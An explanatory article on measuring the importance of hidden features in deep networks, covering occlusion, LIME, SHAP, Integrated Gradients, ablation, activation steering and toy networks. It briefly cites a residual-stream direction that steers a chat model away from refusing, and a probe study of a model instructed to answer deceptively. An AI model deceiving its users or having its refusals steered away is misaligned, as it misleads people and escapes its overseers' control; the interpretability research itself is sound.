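# Measuring the importance of hidden features in deep networks, and why changing the input is not enough

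## Hidden layers, latent features and what "importance" can mean

A deep neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear rule. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the last layer produces the output. The layers in between are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights to make the output correct, but nobody specifies what the hidden layers should compute.

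An attribution is a number that measures how much one thing contributed to a network's output. The best-known attribution methods score parts of the input, such as pixels or words. Others score the features that a network computes in its hidden layers.

### From pixels and words to latent features

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines an eight-layer image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs. The first layer slides 96 filters, each a 7 by 7 grid of weights, over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter produces a map of how strongly each spot in the photograph matches its pattern. The next four layers apply filters to the maps from the layer before. The fifth layer outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6 numbers, 9,216 numbers in all, which the remaining layers combine into a probability for each class.

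To see what the filters respond to, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations of each filter in a sample and traced them back to pixels. Second-layer filters responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Third-layer filters responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Fourth-layer filters responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer filters responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

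Cutting such a network at one hidden layer splits it into two functions:

f(x) = g(h(x)), with z = h(x)

Here x is the input, h stands for all the layers up to the cut, z is the list of numbers at the cut, and g stands for everything after it. The output score f(x) is a single number, such as the probability of "Pomeranian". With the cut after the fifth layer, z has 9,216 entries. Since g takes only z as input, the photograph can affect the score only through those entries. A researcher can also intervene on z directly, by overwriting an entry and running g on the altered list, without changing the photograph.

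One entry of z is a unit, and its value on a given input is its activation. In image networks, "unit" often means a whole filter, since the 36 numbers in its map measure the same pattern at 36 places. A direction is a weighted combination of units. With weights v, its value on an input is v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … . *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews concept-based methods in which a human concept corresponds to a direction of this kind. A latent feature is anything in a hidden layer that can take a value: a unit, a direction, or a component from a dictionary fitted to the activations.

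In language models, looking at units alone is not enough. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal unit that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Few units are this specific, and many respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. One hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have units, so features have to share units. Another difficulty comes from the design of transformers, the usual kind of language model. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. No operation in the residual stream singles out the individual coordinates, so a concept has no particular reason to line up with one. For example, the survey cites research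 that found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a chat model towards or away from refusing a request, though the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

### Four ways of scoring the input

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains more than 150,000 input numbers (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). Scoring them one at a time is slow, and a single pixel seldom matters. The standard methods therefore either group the numbers or use calculus to score them faster.

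Occlusion is the simplest method. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A region's score is the drop in that probability when the square covers it. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The score can change if the covering has a different shape or fill.

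*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes many parts of the input at once. LIME divides the input into words or patches of similar pixels, switches random subsets of them off, and records the network's output each time. It then fits a linear formula with few terms to the results, giving more weight to samples that stay close to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. The paper's best-known example is a text classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were labelled "atheism".

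SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players, the Shapley value. Imagine switching the input features on one after another and noting how much the output changes as each arrives. The change depends on what is already on, so the rule averages over all possible orders. For M features, with v(S) the output when only the set S is present, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

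where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that no other additive scoring has three properties together. The scores and a base value must add up to the prediction, absent features must get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows must not lose credit. A network cannot run on half an input, so they define v(S) as the average prediction over inputs that agree with the original on S. Since the number of sets doubles with every added feature, they also gave an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with weights chosen so as to recover Shapley values.

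Integrated Gradients starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Real networks flatten in the same way. For a photograph of a fireboat that a network recognised with a score of 0.999961, gradient times pixel value, summed over the image, came to 0.000046, according to The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*. The remedy is to choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

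IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the black image brightens into the photograph. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations along the path approximate the integral. For the flat function above, with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full increase in f. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

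SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have proofs of uniqueness, but they can assign different credit to the same inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input half, because neither raises the output until the other has also moved from its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that each uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the uniqueness depends on those assumptions.

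In this arithmetic, xᵢ does not have to be a pixel. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) defines the scored element as part of either the input or a hidden state. Scoring hidden states directly is worth the effort because an input score does not show which latent features carried the effect. Scoring them also makes it more important to know what the score is supposed to mean.

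### What "importance" runs together

A latent feature can carry information that the output never depends on. Researchers usually test whether the information is present with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, and test for dependence by changing the activations and observing the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran both tests on a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the activations at a single shape's position with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a run on a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. These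 results show that the two tests can disagree, but they come from one small model and synthetic images, so they don't establish how often this happens.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a much larger language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, they studied a probe for truthfulness while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They broke the activations into thousands of latent features and ranked these twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the answer was to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Alignment with a probe is therefore weak evidence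 that the model uses a feature. A large activation is no more reliable as evidence. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to the lettering on the car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

Scores for one input also measure something different from scores for a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important overall may not matter near a given input, and vice versa. A dog-face filter can determine the result for one photograph but add almost nothing on average if few photographs contain dogs. The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. A unit that adds 2 to the score on half the inputs and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average contribution of 0 but an average absolute contribution of 2. Tiwari and colleagues averaged absolute gradients, which prevents positive and negative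 values from cancelling but discards the sign.

Importance can also refer to a feature's logical role. In the definitions of Barez and colleagues, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Yeh and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that outputs the exclusive-or of several random bits, which indicates whether the number of ones is odd. If any one bit is missing, the others predict the output no better than chance, so every bit is necessary and none is sufficient. In a network with redundancy, a feature may contribute to the output without being necessary, because another pathway takes over when it is removed. Most features contribute to a behaviour without being either necessary or sufficient. When Huang and Chang copied the activations at a rectangle's position from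 a four-shape image into a run on an image with only the rectangle, the model's count rose from 1 to 2 at some layers. Adding the activations of any two of the other shapes never raised it to 4.

"Sufficient" has a second, weaker meaning. Yeh and colleagues call a set of concepts sufficient if one can recover the model's prediction from the concepts' values alone. This requires only that the concepts contain the necessary information, so a set of features that the later layers ignore could qualify.

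Finally, an importance score always refers to a particular output. LIME explains each class separately, and a feature that raises the score for "Pomeranian" may lower the score for "tennis ball". Even for one class, importance depends on whether the output is measured as a probability or as a logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. With two classes, adding 1 to the logit of one class raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.99 only to 0.996. The choice of output can also reverse the ranking of features. In the experiment of Tiwari and colleagues, the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading far more than the shared features did, but changed the model's answers far less. The shared features were still not important for honesty. In a test on 800 statements, removing them turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way,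 and accuracy did not improve.

### Three small networks for comparison

For real networks, we have no known correct answers to check a measure of importance against, so it helps to look at a few networks small enough that we can see every number. Each of the three networks below has two inputs, and for each we ask why the output at (1, 1) differs from the output at the baseline (0, 0).

| Network | Hidden layer | Output | At (1, 1) | At (0, 0) |
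|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | z₁ = z₂ = ReLU(x₁), z₃ = ReLU(x₂) | 2z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃ | 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Either-or | z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ | min(1, z₁ + z₂) | min(1, 2) = 1 | min(1, 0) = 0 |
| Both-needed | z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ | max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1) | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, −1) = 0 |

In the cancelling network, two units carry the same signal, and the output weights them equally with opposite signs. In the either-or network, one active unit is enough to bring the output to its maximum, so the output flattens like the one-variable function of Sundararajan and colleagues. In the both-needed network, the output stays at zero until the two units together pass a threshold. At (1, 1), every hidden unit in all three networks has an activation of 1, and the output is 1 above the baseline, so differences in the scores must come from how g combines the units and how each method measures importance.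 The description of each method below includes its results on all three networks.

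## Why changing pixels or words does not isolate a latent feature

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all rely on input perturbation, which means they change or delete parts of the input and record what happens to the output. *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2022) treats a network's reliance on a hidden feature as a separate question from its reliance on an input feature such as a person's age. In general, input experiments cannot answer the question about hidden features, as the cancelling network shows. For example, covering a dog's face may lower the score for "Pomeranian" even if the network does not rely on its dog-face filter.

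### One edit moves many features

A small change in the input moves unit j by some amount Δzⱼ, and it usually moves many other units as well. To first order, the output changes by

Δf ≈ Σⱼ (∂g/∂zⱼ) · Δzⱼ

The derivative ∂g/∂zⱼ measures how strongly the later layers respond to unit j when the other units stay fixed. Measuring only the output gives the sum of all the units' contributions. That sum can be large because of one unit or a thousand, and it can be zero when large contributions of opposite sign cancel.

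The cancelling network, which outputs 2z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃, is an example of the zero case. The table compares deleting an input (setting it to 0) with overwriting a single hidden unit.

| Change at input (1, 1) | z₁, z₂, z₃ | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delete x₁ | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delete x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Set z₁ to 0 | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Set z₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | +2 |
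| Set z₃ to 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |

Deleting x₁ does not change the output, because z₁ and z₂ fall together and their contributions cancel. Yet these two units have the largest individual effects in the network. Input-gradient methods have the same problem. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x₁ is 2 − 2 = 0 wherever x₁ is positive, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1.

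In the other two networks, input perturbation works because each unit copies one input, so deleting x₁ has the same effect as setting z₁ to 0. Deleting one input lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the both-needed network but leaves it at 1 in the either-or network, so each unit in the either-or network scores 0. That may not be a sensible score, but overwriting the units directly gives the same result.

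Real hidden layers are more like the cancelling network. In Zeiler and Fergus's classifier, a grey square over the dog's face can change all 96 first-layer maps at once, and every later layer with them. A single learned concept can also appear in the input in many different ways, as Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, so no fixed set of pixels corresponds to "wheel".

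### States that no input produces

Setting z₁ to 0 in the cancelling network gives the activations (0, 1, 1). No input produces these, because z₁ and z₂ are always equal. The reachable states are the points (a, a, b), with a and b at least zero, which form a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. Every input edit leads to a point on this sheet, so choosing the edit more carefully doesn't help.

The reachable states are even sparser in a language model. Its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite, so there are only finitely many possible prompts, while the space of activations is continuous. Digital images are also finite in number, since each colour value usually has only 256 levels. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that the hidden states produced by actual inputs form a countable set at every layer. This does not show that a given intervention misses all of them,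 because an intervention could be chosen to produce one of those states.

Activation steering is a common intervention that adds a fixed vector to a language model's activations at every token to change its behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered activation at any position. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and random initial weights, followed by a finite amount of ordinary training. It covers random vectors and also the usual kind, which researchers compute as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could choose a vector so that the steered activation matches another prompt's activation at one position, but the two runs would then almost surely diverge at the next token.

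Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. They applied it to three small models, with ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. It recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and every model. When they made it accept the nearest token instead, it mostly returned the original prompt, which did not produce the steered behaviour.

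Both the proof and the experiment concern exact matches. A prompt with activations close to the steered ones could have almost the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work. The algorithm also searches only for prompts of the original length. The discreteness of prompts matters a great deal here, because *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that if inputs can be any real numbers, some standard transformer components can produce every possible output, although plain ReLU networks do not necessarily do so.

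Unreachable states are also a problem for researchers who intervene on hidden units. If no input produces (0, 1, 1), the network's output for that state shows behaviour that will never occur in use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from the natural range, such as changes in directions that don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate normally dormant pathways. Setting z₁ to 0 is a reasonable way to find out how the later layers use z₁, but a poor way to find out what the network would do on some other input.

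### Recording the activations does not settle the matter

Suppose a researcher records every hidden activation as well as the output. Each Δzⱼ is then known, and with enough inputs it might seem possible to solve for the missing derivatives. In the cancelling network this still fails. Replace the output weights 2 and −2 by c and −c:

output = c·z₁ − c·z₂ + z₃

Since z₁ = z₂ for every input, the first two terms cancel and the output is z₃, whether c is 2, 0 or 1,000. All these networks therefore have the same activations and outputs on every input. But at (1, 1), setting z₁ to 0 changes the output by −c. This effect can be any number, and experiments that only change the input cannot narrow it down. A regression that favours small weights would give c = 0, which is wrong for the original network.

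*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) uses the same algebra to show how a bank could disguise a discriminatory loan model. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add the term 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible. The example involves input features and deliberate deception, but hidden units that always vary together create the same ambiguity without anyone intending it.

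Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They study sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often select important directions by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs, and then intervene on them. Proposition 1 concerns whether the evidence about which directions are active determines what happens when researchers intervene on them.

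In the notation used here, the data consist of activations z and output scores g(z), possibly rescaled and with noise that averages to zero. An intervention adds an edit Δ(z) to the activations, and ū is the average edit over the inputs. The average effect of the intervention, to first order, is

α = E[Δ(z) · ∇g(z)],

where E is the average over inputs and ∇g is the list of derivatives ∂g/∂zⱼ. Let V be the span of the observed activations' differences, that is, every direction one can build by adding and scaling the differences between pairs of them.

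The proposition has three main assumptions:

- The later layers compute from the edited activations in the same way as from natural ones.
- The function g has a continuous gradient, neither g nor its gradient grows faster than a polynomial, and both the edit and the gradient have finite mean squares.
- The set of functions that the researcher considers possible contains g and stays the same when one adds a linear function or a constant to any member.

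The proof needs only a few lines. Pick any vector ζ at right angles to V and any observed activation z*, and define a rival function

g_ζ(z) = g(z) + ζ · (z − z*).

For every observed z, the difference z − z* lies in V, so the extra term is zero and the rival fits the data exactly as well as g does. But its gradient is ∇g + ζ, which shifts the average effect of the intervention by ū · ζ, with or without the first-order approximation. If ū has any component outside V, a researcher can scale ζ to make the effect any real number, so the data determine neither its size nor its sign.

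In the cancelling network, V contains the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vector ζ = t·(1, −1, 0) is perpendicular to both. Adding it changes the weights 2 and −2 to 2 + t and −(2 + t), which gives the family of networks with weights c and −c again, with c = 2 + t. Setting z₁ to 0 at (1, 1) is the edit (−1, 0, 0), so adding ζ changes the effect of this edit by −t.

The proposition depends heavily on the third assumption. It concerns what one can learn from observed activations and outputs alone, however many inputs one tries. A researcher who also knows the weights of the later layers knows which function g is, and has no other candidates to consider. Guo and colleagues therefore compute the gradients directly in four language models, and they give an exact breakdown of the errors in estimates from observed activations.

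It also applies only to directions outside V, which in practice often means nearly all of them. Guo and colleagues sort their test prompts into groups of at most eleven, so V has at most ten dimensions within a group, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates per token. The median share of the average steering edit that lay outside V was close to 100%. More prompts would make V larger, and they caution that a small span in a sample does not imply a small span in general. V is the entire space if the activations have a probability density.

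Even a full span does not remove the ambiguity, because the reachable states can lie on a bent line or a curved surface. Take a network with one input and two hidden units, z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(x − 1). The inputs 0, 1 and 2 give the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), whose differences span the whole plane, so Proposition 1 no longer applies. But for every input, z₂ equals ReLU(z₁ − 1). Suppose the output is

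z₁ + t·(z₂ − ReLU(z₁ − 1)).

The term in brackets is zero on every reachable state, so all values of t give the same output for every input. At x = 2, setting z₂ to 0 changes the output by −t, which again could be any number. More generally, Anders and colleagues prove that any smooth function on a smooth surface extends to the surrounding space with any choice of slopes at right angles to the surface.

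If some other input x′ produces the same state as the intervention, the effect of the intervention is f(x′) − f(x), and an input experiment measures it exactly. This happened in the table, where deleting x₂ gave the same result as setting z₃ to 0. If no input produces that state or comes close to it, we need to know g to find the effect.

### Additional difficulties with words

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. The first-order formula describes small changes, so it poorly predicts the effect of replacing one word with another. Researchers can shift the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but the shifted lists generally don't correspond to any text.

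Changing a word also affects activations at later positions. In the GPT family of models, the activation at each position depends on that position's token and all earlier ones. Nikolaou and colleagues proved, under assumptions like those of the steering theorem, that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last token. They ran billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation. The theorem applies to every position in a prompt, because each is the last position of a shorter prompt. Replacing the third token of a ten-token prompt therefore changes the activations at all eight positions from the third onwards. Some of these changes may be tiny, since the theorem doesn't set a minimum size for the difference.

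Deleting a word can make the text ungrammatical. Removing "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a normal English sentence with the opposite meaning, but removing "was" leaves "The film not good", which is rare in written text. If a sentiment model's score changes after the second deletion, part of the change may be due to the broken grammar rather than the missing word. Deletion also moves every later word to an earlier position. Replacing the word with a neutral symbol keeps the positions intact, but the text is still odd.

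### When an input change can isolate a feature

In some circumstances, a change in the input can move one latent feature and leave the others where they are. The condition concerns the Jacobian of h, the table J of all the derivatives ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input number. For small changes, Δz ≈ J Δx. If no row of J is a weighted sum of the others (the Jacobian then has full row rank), then some input change produces any small hidden change one likes. To move unit j by a small amount ε and leave the rest alone, one can use

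Δx = ε Jᵀ(J Jᵀ)⁻¹ eⱼ,

where eⱼ is the list with 1 in place j and 0 elsewhere. The resulting change in the output, divided by ε, approximates ∂g/∂zⱼ.

For example, let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Changing either input alone moves both units, but raising both inputs by ½ raises z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ unchanged. An input change can isolate a unit if that unit's row is not a weighted sum of the other rows. In the cancelling network at (1, 1), the rows are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third row is independent, so changing x₂ isolates z₃. The first two rows are identical, so no input change isolates z₁ or z₂.

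Whether real networks meet the condition depends on the layer and the input. Zeiler and Fergus's fifth layer has 9,216 units and the input has more than 150,000 numbers, so the condition is possible as far as dimensions go. But an inactive ReLU does not respond to small changes, so its row in J is all zeros, and a single such row rules out full row rank. The active units may still be separable from one another.

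Depth makes the condition harder to meet. J is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that the rank can only stay level or fall from layer to layer. They measured part of the Jacobian in several image classifiers and found that the rank did fall. They also found that ResNet-50 needed 131 of the 2,048 directions in its last hidden layer to keep 95% of its performance, and a small vision transformer needed 109 of 192. These counts show that much of the layer is redundant for classification, but not that its activations cannot move in the other directions. However, according to *Transforming Rank* (2026), a network preserves rank when each layer makes only a small addition to its input, although training then does less to make the layers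 build on one another.

Full rank helps little if two rows are nearly the same. Let z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + 0.001·x₂. Raising z₁ by 1 while holding z₂ fixed requires lowering x₂ by 1,000. In a real network, a change that large would usually be far outside the range where the first-order formula is accurate, and for pixels it may also exceed the allowed values.

The more basic difficulty is that finding the right Δx requires J, and computing J requires access to the inside of the network. A researcher with that access can compute ∂g/∂zⱼ directly, without changing the input. So although the Jacobian method shows that an input change can sometimes isolate a feature, there is seldom a reason to make one. The method also gives only a local slope, and switching a unit off entirely may have a quite different effect, as the flat part of the either-or network illustrates.

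The calculated edit may also look unlike anything in a natural photograph, because nothing in the formula keeps the image realistic. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for pixel changes that were too small to see and left the predicted label unchanged, but altered the map of important pixels as much as possible. They succeeded with several standard methods, including Integrated Gradients. Such edits can change one quantity a lot while keeping another fixed, but they provide little evidence about how the network behaves on ordinary images.

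### Optimised inputs, generated images and matched sentences

Another method uses optimisation to search for an input that makes one unit as active as possible. The resulting picture can show what the unit responds to, but Leino and colleagues object that it does not connect the unit to the predictions it causes. In the cancelling network, raising x₁ can make z₁ arbitrarily large, but z₂ rises with it and the output stays the same. Adding a penalty for changing the other units would amount to using the Jacobian method with larger steps, and would still not separate z₁ from z₂.

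Generative models offer a way to make realistic edits to something more meaningful than a pixel. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C, such as the presence of a car, as

CaCE(C) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is an image. The expression do(C = 1) means that one steps into the process that generates the images and makes the concept present. This differs from selecting images that already contain it, because cars often appear together with other things, such as bicycles.

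In one experiment, a classifier learned to separate horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the classifier learned to disregard colour. Recolouring a bar did not change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a method that scores directions in a hidden layer, still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, probably because colour and class were so closely correlated.

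The definition assumes that one can change a concept and leave all the others alone, which is impossible in some cases, such as when two concepts exclude each other. One also cannot intervene in the process that produced a photograph, so Goyal and colleagues train a model that generates images from a concept label. This model can learn the same correlations as any other, and may generate a car when given the label "bicycle". They checked its estimates on artificial datasets where they could calculate the true effect, and they do not claim that their method removes the problem completely.

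*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which uses the classifier under study to train the image generator. A generator trained only to produce realistic images may leave out visual details that matter to the classifier, such as a subtle sign of disease. StylEx therefore gives the generator the classifier's intended output as an extra input, and penalises it when the classifier's output differs between an original image and its reconstruction. As a result, the generator's internal controls tend to include attributes that affect the classifier.

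These methods produce better edits than a grey square does, but they isolate a concept in the image or a control in the generator, and the classifier's hidden units still change together. Suppose x₁ in the cancelling network is the colour of a bar. The causal effect of colour is then exactly zero, which is correct because colour does not change the prediction. But two hidden units carry colour, with weights of 2 and −2. The zero effect in the bar experiment could likewise come from hidden units that respond to colour and cancel each other out.

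For text, the usual remedy is a matched pair of phrases, such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets". A language model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are". Both phrases are natural, and as long as "key" and "keys" are each a single token, the later words keep their positions. This avoids the problems with deletion, but the comparison still measures the combined effect of many activations, because every activation from the second word onwards can differ between the two phrases. Matched pairs are more informative when activations from the run on the second phrase are copied into the run on the first, as in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for locating mechanisms in language models.

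### What input perturbation measures well

Input perturbation is a sound way to measure the effect of the input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a network as a causal model in which the input comes from outside and fixed equations determine everything else. Changing a pixel and setting a neuron to zero are both legitimate experiments, but the first intervenes on the input and the second on a variable later in the chain.

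Changing pixels in a single image also avoids the problem of correlated causes that affects concepts. Goyal and colleagues note that the pixels completely determine the output, so no hidden common cause can distort the comparison. They make an exception for methods that fill in the deleted pixels with a model trained on data, which can bring the correlations back. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) isolates the effect of chosen inputs by setting them to a baseline value, and cautions that the result can depend heavily on the baseline. Occlusion measures exactly how much the score for "Pomeranian" falls when a grey square covers the dog's face, but a different replacement could give a different result.

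Experiments that change the input require only the ability to run the network, and they only put it into states it can reach in use. This makes them more relevant than interventions on hidden features for predicting how a deployed model will respond to its users. Mishra and colleagues conclude from their theorem that successfully steering a model does not show that there is a prompt with the same effect.

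Input edits are also useful for studying latent features if the researcher records the activations. Comparing the activations before and after an edit shows how much each feature responds to the dog's face, which gives Δzⱼ for each term of the first-order sum. The other factor, ∂g/∂zⱼ, depends on the later layers. Measuring it requires differentiating g, or overwriting zⱼ and rerunning the later layers.

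## Ablation: removing a unit and choosing what replaces it

Ablation replaces a latent feature's value during a run with one meant to carry no information about the input, and the later layers compute from the altered activations. If the predictions get much worse, the feature was important. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that most studies of hidden components measure importance this way, but that researchers disagree about what the replacement should be. In their main test, the choice changed a typical component's importance score by a factor of about nine.

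### The ablation score

Researchers usually measure performance with a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The ablation score of feature j is

Δⱼ = average loss with feature j replaced − average loss of the full network,

so a positive score means that the replacement did damage. The loss can compare the predictions with the correct labels or with the predictions of the full network. Li and Janson use the full network's predictions, so a feature that causes a mistake still counts as important.

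For an output score on a single input, where a higher number means a stronger prediction, the subtraction goes the other way round:

Δⱼ(x) = g(z) − g(z with zⱼ replaced)

With zero as the replacement, the three example networks have these scores at (1, 1):

| Network | Full output | Output with z₁, z₂ (and z₃) set to 0 in turn | Ablation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | 1 | −1, 3, 0 | 2, −2, 1 |
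| Either-or | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both-needed | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the cancelling network, ablation detects the two opposing units that input perturbation misses. It works less well in the other two networks, where the output is 1 above the baseline but the scores add up to 0 in the either-or network and to 2 in the both-needed network. An ablation score measures how much the output drops when one unit is removed and everything else stays in place, so a unit with a substitute gets no credit, and two units that depend on each other each get full credit for the same result. Scores add up correctly only if the later layers sum the units' separate contributions, as they do in the cancelling network. Shapley values and learned masks address this by removing many units together.

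### What to put in the feature's place

| Method | Replacement for zⱼ(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of zⱼ over a dataset |
| Resample ablation | zⱼ(x′), where x′ is a random other input |
| Matched-input ablation | zⱼ(x°), where x° is a neutral version of the same input |
| Noise | zⱼ(x) plus random noise |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that gives the lowest average loss |

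Li and Janson call an ablation "total" if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Adding noise or using a matched input leaves some information about the original input in place, so these ablations are partial.

Matched-input ablation, which most papers call counterfactual ablation, needs a specially designed matched input for each original input. For example, GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The matched input uses other names, picked at random, which keeps the sentence's structure and removes only the information about who is who. Researchers have to devise such a scheme for every new task, and some tasks may not have one.

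Whether setting a unit to zero does more damage than setting it to its mean activation depends on the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, 2018) found that in image classifiers, fixing filters at their mean activation hurt accuracy more than setting them to zero. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, 2024) found the opposite in GPT-2 small. They went through the model from the last layer to the first and discarded every component whose ablation barely changed the predictions on a task, such as completing three-letter acronyms. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the model had lost more than about a fifth of its parameters, but with mean ablation they could discard a third and keep perfect accuracy on the acronyms.

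The difference probably arises because zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit, whereas a transformer component almost always adds something to the residual stream. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that removing this contribution gives later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. A drawback of mean ablation is that if the output depends on a unit through a fixed weight, the unit's signed scores average to exactly zero over the dataset, because its deviations from the mean cancel out.

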